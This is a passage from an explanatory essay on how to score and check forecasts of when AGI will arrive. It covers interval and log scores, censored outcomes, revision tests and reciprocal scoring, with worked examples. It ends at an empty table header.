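The hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value, only partly measures how good a person's or a simulation's ranges are. It also works badly as a basis for rewards, because people can reach the target with useless ranges. In an example from Dorst, someone who has to give ten 90% ranges hits exactly 90% by answering "between zero and infinity" nine times and then putting the population of the United Kingdom between one and two million. Paying for narrow ranges as well doesn't help, because the width people choose then depends on the size of the payment. Statisticians have had a better solution since about 1970.

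### Making honesty the best policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already uses *proper scoring rules*, which give people their best average score when they state what they believe. Some sensible-looking scores reward misreporting instead. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a fair die will show a six, and their score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates that an honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false answer of 5% scores 0.80.

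For ranges, the usual proper rule is the *interval score*. If the range has a stated probability of 1 − α, then

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year by which the outcome misses the range adds ten points. Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters give 80% ranges for the arrival of AGI. Gita says 2028 to 2036, and Hugo says 2027 to 2060.

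| AGI arrives in | Gita's score | Hugo's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 8 | 33 |
| 2038 | 28 | 33 |
| 2045 | 98 | 33 |
| 2070 | 348 | 133 |

Gita does better if AGI arrives before the middle of 2038, and Hugo does better if it arrives later.

The multiplier of ten makes an honest range the best answer. Suppose Gita considers moving the late end of her range a year later. She would lose one point for the extra width, but avoid losing ten if AGI arrives after the new end. If she gives that a 10% chance, she expects to avoid losing exactly one point, so she has no reason to move. If she gives it a 15% chance, she expects to avoid losing 1.5 points, so she should keep moving the end later until the chance of a later arrival falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the early end.

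A method for producing ranges can have the right hit rate and a small average width and still be worse than another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series of numbers in which the next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. They compared three ways of producing 95% ranges, using 100,000 ranges for each.

| Method | Hit rate | Average width | Average interval score |
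|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quantiles for each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range at every step | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest possible average width | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method reduced width by giving extremely narrow ranges when the next value was hardest to predict. Its misses were therefore large, and the interval score penalizes larger misses more.

An overall hit rate can also hide errors that cancel out, as Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome 95% of the time for company revenues and 65% of the time for AI test scores, the average is 80%, but the ranges are miscalibrated on both subjects. Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts, which measure how hard the outcomes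 are to predict, how well the forecaster tells one case from another, and how much miscalibration worsens the score. The split needs many past forecasts, so it could help assess a forecaster's record on test questions but not a single range for AGI.

### Scoring quantiles and whole curves

The interval score combines two simpler penalties, one for each end of the range. The *quantile loss* for a date *q*, given as the quantile with probability *p*, is

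*p* × (outcome − *q*) if the outcome is later than *q*

(1 − *p*) × (*q* − outcome) if the outcome is earlier than *q*

At the 90% quantile, each year that AGI arrives after the forecast date adds 0.9 to the loss, and each year that it arrives before adds only 0.1. If AGI arrives in 2045, Gita's loss is 1.7 for the early end of her range and 8.1 for the late end, a total of 9.8. Multiplying this by 2 ÷ α gives her interval score of 98. The quantile loss is useful for surveys like the Forecasting Research Institute's, which ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, because the organisers can add up the three losses.

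Questioners have to say which quantiles they want. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports a proof that no score can make honesty the best strategy when someone is asked instead for the shortest range they are 80% sure of.

If a forecaster has given a whole cumulative curve, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) measures how far the curve was from what happened. A version that checks the curve once a year is

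CRPS = sum over all years of (*F* − *H*)²

where *F* is the forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived by the end of that year, and *H* is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. Each year thus contributes a Brier score for the question "Has AGI arrived yet?" (The continuous version uses an integral instead of a sum.) Lower is better, and the result is in years. For someone who names a single year with complete certainty, it equals the number of years by which they were wrong. In *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, this was the score for numeric questions.

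The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the forecast is a smooth curve. A higher log score is better, and a forecaster who gave the right year a probability of 100% would score zero. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the log score to Good (1952) and the CRPS to Matheson and Winkler (1976).

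To apply these scores to Gita and Hugo, we need their whole curves. Suppose Gita gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and 10% by the end of 2028, and then adds ten percentage points a year until she reaches 90% at the end of 2036. Hugo gives 10% by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2060, and his curve rises evenly between those dates. If AGI arrives in 2035, Gita gets a log score of −2.30, because she gave that year a 10% chance, and Hugo gets −3.58, because he gave it 2.8%. If AGI arrives in 2045 instead, Hugo scores −3.78. Gita's score depends on how she spread her last 10%, which we can't tell from her 80% range. If she spread it evenly over the next twenty years, she scores −5.30, and if she gave 2045 no chance, she scores minus infinity.

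The log score gives no credit for a near miss. If AGI arrives in 2045, a forecaster who was almost certain of 2044 scores as badly as one who was almost certain of 2030, provided both gave 2045 the same small probability. The CRPS gives credit for being close, but it penalizes forecasters only mildly for ruling out what happened. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) treats the choice between scores as depending on how the forecast will be used. An official may suffer badly from relying on an AI forecaster who wrongly ruled out an early date, which is a reason to prefer the log score. But under the log score, one disastrous answer can outweigh a long run of good ones. On a yes-or-no question, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the answer is yes and worsens it by 2.3 if the answer is no.

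### Years or log years

The interval score adds a ten-point penalty when an 80% range misses by one year, whether the forecaster expected AGI in two years or in forty. An alternative is to score the logarithm of the number of years from the date of the forecast to the arrival of AGI, so that being wrong by a factor of two always adds the same penalty. Gneiting and Raftery proved that quantile scores remain proper after any transformation that keeps the dates in order, as taking logarithms does.

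Gita's range is 2 to 10 years from the end of 2026, and Hugo's is 1 to 34. On a log scale, Gita's range has a width of ln(10 ÷ 2), or about 1.6, and Hugo's has a width of ln(34 ÷ 1), or about 3.5.

| AGI arrives in | Gita, in years | Hugo, in years | Gita, in log years | Hugo, in log years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18 | 33 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 2035 | 8 | 33 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 2045 | 98 | 33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

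The two scales rank the forecasters differently if AGI arrives in 2027. In years, Gita missed by only one, and her narrow range more than makes up for it. In log years, her miss is about as bad as if AGI had arrived in 2045, because AGI took half as long as the early end of her range allowed. An official who would have had one year to prepare instead of two might well think the log scale is fairer.

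*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that taking logarithms before scoring changed the ranking of models that had forecast COVID-19 in Europe. Logarithms also stop the largest quantities from dominating an average score. If a forecaster answers some questions about next year and others about the next fifty years, an average score in years will mostly reflect the long-range questions, where errors can be much larger.

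A range that starts a few days from now is very wide in log years, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the time from now approaches zero. Bosse and colleagues avoided a similar problem by adding one to every case count before taking logarithms, and one could likewise add a year to every time from now. The organisers should choose the scale before they see any outcomes, because otherwise they could pick the one that favours their preferred forecaster. The log score doesn't require this choice, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same on either scale.

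### When AGI hasn't arrived yet

An outcome is *censored* if we know only that it had not happened by a certain date. If 2036 ends without AGI, for example, nobody will know whether it will arrive in 2037, in 2090, or never.

Scoring only the events that have happened favours whoever gave the earliest dates. Suppose five of ten AI feats happen by 2036. A forecaster who gave each a 50% chance of happening by then was well calibrated, but if the organisers score only the five that happened, someone who gave each a 99% chance will look much better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this fault in tests of AI forecasters. In one set of questions, at least 3.8% had been settled early by events, and a model that knew this could work out the answers without forecasting. For example, if an examiner already knows, before 2036, whether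 Sudan will have a civil war by then, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can already be checked.

By that standard, nobody can yet score a question about the year in which AGI arrives, but at the end of 2036 anyone could score whether it had arrived by then and, if so, when. The log score handles this easily:

- If AGI arrived before the cut-off date, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the year in which it arrived.
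- If it didn't, the score is ln(1 − *F*), where *F* is the probability given to arrival by the cut-off date.

Gita gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and Hugo gave 35%. If 2036 ends without AGI, Gita scores ln 0.10, or −2.30, and Hugo scores ln 0.65, or −0.43. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that this version of the log score is proper.

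Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, show how to adapt other scores. Their method is to treat the forecast in the same way as the outcome. Since the organisers can't distinguish one arrival after 2036 from another, they combine all of a forecaster's probability after 2036 into a single answer, "later", before applying the score. For the CRPS, this means adding up the yearly terms only as far as 2036:

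| Situation at the end of 2036 | Gita's CRPS | Hugo's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived | 2.85 | 0.57 |
| AGI arrived in 2031 | 1.05 | 3.20 |

The sum has to stop at 2036 even if AGI has arrived. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version that kept adding terms for later years whenever the event had happened, and described it as proper. Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't. Under that version, if AGI arrived in 2031, the probability Hugo had placed after 2036 would worsen his score by at least 3.8 points. He could avoid this by moving that probability to the last day of 2036, which would barely worsen his score if AGI didn't arrive. His best strategy would therefore be to claim that AGI was certain by the cut-off date, whatever he believed. In an example that Rindt and colleagues constructed, a false curve scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better.

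The interval score can also stay proper with a cut-off, but it may provide very little information. If the outcome or either end of a range falls after the cut-off, the organisers move it back to the cut-off. If 2036 ends without AGI, Gita's score is 8 and Hugo's is 9, because his late end moves from 2060 to 2036 and neither range has missed yet. If 2040 also ends without AGI, a score with a 2040 cut-off gives Gita 48 and Hugo 13. Gita's mistake shows up sooner in the log score and the CRPS because they use the probabilities inside her range as well as its ends.

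A cut-off also handles forecasts that give some probability to "never". Suppose Hugo thought there was a 15% chance that AGI would never arrive. He would have no 90% quantile, so his 80% range would be infinitely wide and his interval score infinite. If AGI did arrive, his CRPS would be infinite too, because his curve would never rise above 85%. With a cut-off in 2100, "never" and "after 2100" become the same answer, and both scores are finite.

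The organisers need to fix the cut-off in advance, or at least choose it for reasons unrelated to when AGI arrives. If they ended a survey because AI progress had stalled and their sponsor had lost interest, the scores could mislead. The organisers also shouldn't fill in missing outcomes from the forecast they are judging. Jonkers and colleagues tested several older scores that do something similar. In some simulations, these scores ranked the true curve below false ones, and in the worst cases they ranked it last out of five. The scores with a fixed adjustment ranked the true curve first every time.

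No method can score the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cut-off. A third forecaster could have the same curve as Hugo up to 2036 but think that AGI will never arrive if it hasn't arrived by then. Hugo's median is 2043 and the third forecaster has no median, yet they will have identical scores on every rule at the end of 2036. Cut-off scores are also not very informative in the early years. If 2026 ends without AGI, someone who gave it a 10% chance by then will have a log score of −0.11, and someone who gave it 1% will have −0.01. Such a small difference is almost no evidence of which of them has the better range for the decades ahead.

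### How Metaculus scores dates

Metaculus says it uses the log score for date questions because it wants to forecast unlikely events with serious consequences. Each question has a first and last date, and the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date when the event happens. Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every curve so that nobody can score minus infinity. If the event happens after the last date, Metaculus applies the cut-off log score, with the last date as the cut-off, and scores only the total probability the forecaster placed after it, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

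Metaculus then converts log scores into two figures that are easier to read. The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with a flat curve, which scores zero. The *Peer score* compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question, which adjusts for how hard the question is.

People can change their forecasts while a question is open, so Metaculus averages each person's score over time. Some questions, such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", can end early only with a yes. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the day such a question ended, people could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later. It therefore averages over the whole planned life of the question and counts a zero for any time left after an early answer. A question about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 needs the same scoring rule because it can also end early only with a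 yes.

A date question whose range runs to 2100 may go unscored for decades. Platforms could add yes-or-no questions about arrival by 2030, 2035 and 2040, which would give proper scores much sooner.

### How little a short record proves

A proper score removes the reward for dishonesty, but luck still affects the result. If a forecaster is calibrated, seven or fewer of ten independent 90% ranges will contain the answer about 7% of the time. Someone whose "90%" ranges really contain the answer 70% of the time will still get eight or more right 38% of the time, so ten questions will often fail to expose serious overprecision. With forty questions, the organisers could treat eight or more misses as a warning sign. They would then wrongly suspect a calibrated forecaster 4% of the time and overlook the overprecise one 6% of the time.

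Those figures assume that the questions are independent, but one surprise can affect many questions about AI at once. A standard formula estimates how much this matters. If there are *n* questions and the correlation between the results on any two of them is *r*, they carry as much information about the forecaster's hit rate as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Number of questions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
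|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a million questions would give no more information than two independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.1 give more information than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to sources of information. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. By the same formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

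Large prizes for first place can tempt people to gamble even under a proper scoring rule, especially when the answers to many questions depend on the same cause. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and all ten questions in a tournament will resolve yes if progress is fast and no if it is slow. An honest forecaster says 50% to each and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% to each has an even chance of scoring 0.01 or 0.81. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasters could top a ranking this way by staking all their answers on one election result.

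Metaculus reduces the problem by giving less weight to questions highly correlated with others in the same tournament, and by sharing the prize money among many forecasters. It describes its tournament rules as essentially proper if there are enough independent questions. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues write in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that all earlier theoretical work on keeping such competitions honest had assumed independent events. They prove the first guarantees that a competition with correlated events can pick an accurate forecaster and keep the entrants approximately truthful.

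## Checking calibration before the outcome is known

Organisers can't apply a scoring rule to a forecast until the event happens or a deadline passes, but some faults in ranges for AI's arrival show up much sooner. Two people's ranges may contradict each other, or one person's estimated date may move around more than their range allowed for. Organisers can also score forecasts of intermediate events, or compare people's forecasts with one another straight away.

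### Ranges that cannot all be right

If one person's 90% range for AGI runs from 2028 to 2036 and another's runs from 2045 to 2090, at least one of the ranges will miss, whatever happens. Similarly, a large group's hit rate is highest if AGI arrives in the year that the most ranges contain, so the hit rate can't exceed the share of ranges containing that year.

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to give 90% ranges for questions about AI. On one question, no possible answer lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half were certain to miss. Carlini had noticed that many people held very confident opinions about AI's future, and he thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier.

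One such question doesn't prove that the forecasters are badly calibrated, because calibrated people can occasionally fail this test. But if their 90% ranges miss the answer 10% of the time on average, then at most one question in five can have half its ranges miss, since 20% of 50% is already 10%. A survey in which a third of the questions had this problem would show overprecision before any of the answers were known.

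Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If the experts' midpoints and each expert's own forecast follow bell curves of the same width, 90% of the experts' 90% ranges contain the average midpoint, and fewer contain any other value. Such a panel just passes the overlap test, but 90% of its ranges can contain the outcome only if the outcome falls exactly on that average. If the midpoints were spread twice as widely as each expert's own curve, no outcome could lie inside more than 59% of the ranges.

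Ranges for AI's arrival are often wide enough to pass a check for overlap. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 90% range of 2035 to 2120 for a demanding test of general AI, and the experts gave 2029 to 2097. The ranges overlap by 62 years, although the groups' median dates, 2060 and 2046, were 14 years apart.

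A group can pass the overlap check even if everyone in it makes the same error. If a hundred people all answer "2028 to 2032", their ranges overlap perfectly, but all of them will miss if AGI arrives in 2040.

### Revisions that are too large or too small

People who follow AI expect to learn things that will change their forecasts, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If they know that next summer they will forecast a date two years earlier, they have a reason to move their date now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) makes this point about its author's own forecasts, though the author also admits to feeling that they know which way the next revision will go.

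The size of revisions should also match the range. A forecaster's uncertainty today has two parts: the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch of news, and the amount by which the news is likely to move the forecast. For the mean date, this gives an exact rule:

expected value of (new mean − old mean)² = expected fall in variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the possible dates from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose Ines's curve for AGI is a bell curve with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of ten years, which makes her 80% range about 26 years wide. If she expects a year's news to cut the standard deviation to nine, she expects her variance to fall by 19, from 100 to 81. The squared change in her mean should therefore average 19, so a typical revision is about 4.4 years. If her range narrows by this much every year while her mean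 hardly moves, she is probably growing more confident than the news justifies. If her mean keeps jumping by ten years while her range stays as wide as before, either the range was too narrow or she is overreacting.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a version for probabilities. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster who starts from correct beliefs, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

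The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. Half the time, the first toss is tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Otherwise, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, as the rule requires.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they would have had to be implausibly large to explain the excess. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to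 weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI who adjusts a date after every new model might therefore move it too much in ordinary months and too little after a breakthrough.

Researchers have used the same principle on language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) takes questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and tests whether a model's starting probability predicts which way further reasoning will move it. It shouldn't, and if high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, the model is entrenching its first opinion. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy measurements bias both this test and the one by Augenblick and Rabin, because a first reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower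 one, which looks like overreaction.

The test needs a lot of data. For a single event that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's general proof lets us reject rationality only if total movement exceeds 2.69. A forecaster moving between 50% and 70% would need 68 swings to exceed that. Augenblick and Rabin suspect the true threshold is about 1.31, which would still take 33 swings. For a collection of events, they suggest a total movement of at least 3, or about twelve settled questions that each started at 50%. The test also can't detect a forecaster who keeps a steady but mistaken view of how AI works, and anyone who never revises a forecast will pass.

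### The record of revised dates

The AI Futures Project has published the history of its two best-known forecasters' median dates for AGI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
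| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The large early moves and the later reversals don't prove poor calibration. Augenblick and Rabin showed that any series of mean dates, however erratic, is consistent with a rational forecaster if we don't know how wide the ranges were. The table has no ranges, and its dates are medians, for which the rule about means needn't hold. Some entries are also rough. The project inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probability given to a single year, 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which is not quite the same event as AGI.

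Probabilities for a fixed year make a better test. Lifland gave transformative AI by 2036 a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, which puts the figure for 2036 at a little over 50%. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% should reach 50% at most one time in five, since about half of the events that reach 50% should happen. So this rise would be only mildly surprising if the definitions matched. Many other forecasters made similar revisions, but they were reacting to the same news, so these don't amount to many independent tests.

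Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. The 80% range, which had been between mid-2027 and 2085, narrowed to between June 2027 and October 2070. If we measure time on a log scale from the start of 2026 and treat the forecast distributions as bell-shaped, the squared change in the median is 0.24 and the fall in variance is 0.27. These match well, though one revision can match by luck and the distributions are somewhat lopsided. Lifland and colleagues described the August dates as only slightly earlier than their previous ones, but felt somewhat more confident in them. Gaining confidence while the dates barely move is reasonable once, because news sometimes confirms what a forecaster already thought, but it would be suspicious if it happened at every update.

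The direction of revisions is harder to interpret than their size. FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, that several then moved them later, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. But dates should drift later as long as AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, so the average wait is 20 years. After a year without AGI, the average wait is still 20 years, so the mean date is a year later. The expected revision is still zero, because the 5% chance that AGI arrives 19 years early balances the 95% chance that the mean date moves one year later. We see only the history in which AGI hasn't arrived, so some of the moves to later dates are what a calibrated forecaster would make.

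Group forecasts are even harder to test. The combined date for HLMI in the large surveys of AI researchers was 2061 in 2016, about 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Metaculus's median for AGI went from 2040 in October 2022 to 2033 in February 2026. In each case, some of the respondents had changed, which can move a group's date even if nobody changes their mind. A proper test would ask the same people again and compare each person's revision with their earlier range. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to make this possible with its 2026 survey, which for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

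### Questions that settle sooner

A near-term question about AI helps to check a forecast of AGI only if the answer would change the forecast. The organisers can test this by asking for *conditional forecasts*, which are the probability of AGI by some year if the near-term event happens and the probability if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster, Lena, gives AGI a 46% chance by 2040.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | AGI by 2040 if it happens | AGI by 2040 if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
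|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes month-long software projects | 40% | 70% | 30% | 15% |
| AI runs a profitable company with no human staff | 5% | 95% | 43% | 5% |
| AI gets the top mark in a new exam | 50% | 48% | 44% | 0.2% |

The last column uses Augenblick and Rabin's measure. If *q* is the chance of the event, *a* and *b* are the two conditional probabilities, and *p* is the overall chance of AGI, the share of uncertainty that the answer should remove is

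*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)² ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

The event involving the company would be the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely that Lena can expect to learn less from that question than from the software question. Her view of the exam barely affects her view of AGI, so she would learn little about her range from a hundred questions like it.

Conditional forecasts allow three checks. First, the organisers can check today whether Lena's answers agree. Her conditional forecasts imply an overall probability of 46% (40% of 70% plus 60% of 30%), so an outright answer of 60% would be inconsistent with them. Second, at the end of 2028, they can score her 40% forecast for the software event. Third, they can see whether she moves to 70% or 30%, as she said she would. If the event happens and she stays at 46%, she needs to point to other news that cancelled out its effect.

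Few AI forecasters have written down in advance how particular results would change their forecasts, so it is hard to tell why those forecasts changed. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland attributed the move to a 2050 median partly to AI's unexpectedly good results on the MATH benchmark, but also to Kokotajlo's work and to reconsidering earlier doubts. Nobody can now tell how much each of the three contributed. A forecast in 2021 of the form "2050 if AI scores above 50% on MATH by mid-2022, otherwise 2062" would have shown how much the benchmark mattered.

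Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that the AI Digest survey helps to track the view that AI will speed up AI research and so cause a surge in its own abilities. One survey question was about RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) called it one of the best indicators of whether such a speed-up would happen, and reported that an OpenAI model had beaten the median human expert by May 2025. But the final score for the year almost exactly matched the median forecast, and a result that most people expected gives them little reason to change their dates. To settle a dispute, organisers need a question on which the two sides give different forecasts. If people who expect AGI soon give an event an 80% chance, sceptics give it 20%, and it happens, the odds of the first view relative to the second quadruple.

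Organisers can also ask forecasters which questions would be most informative. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes scoring people on how well they predict which questions other forecasters will judge most informative. In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute released a study of "conditional trees", which link informative questions in branches. Its 2026 survey covered what would enable or block AGI by 2040.

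Conditional forecasts still leave the most important numbers unscored. If AI does complete month-long projects by 2028, nobody will learn whether Lena's 30% for the case where it doesn't was right, and they will have to wait until 2040 for evidence on her 70%. A good score on the 2028 forecast doesn't show that she understands what the result implies about AGI.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

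Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will settle for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully can best predict its median by doing the same.

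The method can also reward forecasters who do little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero, if they all said 100 million after a quick search, or if they all said 500 million after serious modelling. The careful answer becomes the only safe choice if they all know that at least one of them always does the work, and all believe that careful work leads to the same number.

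People might also copy a bias they expect in the other team, collude with a friend on that team, or leave out something they think only they know. Large teams are meant to solve the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But one discovery won't move a team's median unless the finder persuades many of the others, so large teams solve the problem only if their members discuss what they find well.

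Karger and colleagues tested the idea with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win $100 for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The median accuracy scores for best guesses were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than the random draw.

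The evidence is weaker for ranges. Participants gave five quantiles for each quantity, and on a measure using all five, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly but significantly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). That measure adds up the squared distance of each quantile from the truth, so it doesn't test calibration. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives quantiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, the temperature turns out to be 75, and the penalty is 1,125. Someone who answered 80 five times would get a penalty of only 125, despite being certain of the wrong temperature.

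Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they probably considered far better forecasters than themselves. They had good reason to treat those answers as close to the truth, but two equally skilled teams of AI experts might not have good reason to treat each other's answers that way. Experts may also be better at colluding. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer, and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet. In one experiment on a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they reported less truthfully than people paid a flat fee.

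If experts generally give ranges that are too narrow (overprecision), reciprocal scoring rewards them for continuing to do so. Suppose an expert thinks the 90% quantile for AGI should be 2090 but expects the other team's median answer to be 2060. The expert would then expect the highest reward for answering 2060.

Skill at predicting others may not indicate good judgement either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, among both superforecasters and experts, those who predicted other people's forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of the risk of human extinction. They may have been better informed, but people with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others will forecast.

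### Letting a later panel decide

People may never agree on whether AGI has arrived, so some organisers ask forecasters to predict what particular people will say about it. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability that he would do so was 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The domain experts' medians were 46% and 87%.

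Forecasting whether Bostrom will agree that AGI exists is different from forecasting AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that he would agree by 2050, but in a survey after the tournament they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question. Still, Hadshar's figures show that it would be misleading to report the 21% as a chance of AGI by 2050.

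The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with its panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and titotal then identified the mistake.

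According to titotal, the institute mixed up three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that most panelists will say progress was rapid, and the share of panelists who will say so. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 23% of 90% plus 77% of 20%, or about 36%. Under the institute's rule, which penalises squared errors, 36% is the best answer. If the rule penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two shares.

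Working backwards from the published 23% is harder, because it depends on what the experts thought of their colleagues:

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Many panelists probably didn't do any such calculation. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some answers may therefore be plain probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can tell which.

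According to a comment on its post *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about votes, arguing that researchers can score the answers and that a group's judgement is more trustworthy than that of one stubborn member. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted much of this, but replied that a single question can't separate what experts think about AI from what they think about the panel. Asking experts first for the chance of rapid progress and then for a forecast of the vote would solve the problem, although the institute could score only the forecast.

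The panel's AGI question is less confusing, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree that AGI exists. But the answer still depends on how forecasters expect the panel to vote as well as on what they expect from AI. Panelists who stay until the vote also have a reason to vote for whatever makes their old forecasts look good.

### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can detect | How people could game it | What it tests |
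|---|---|---|---|
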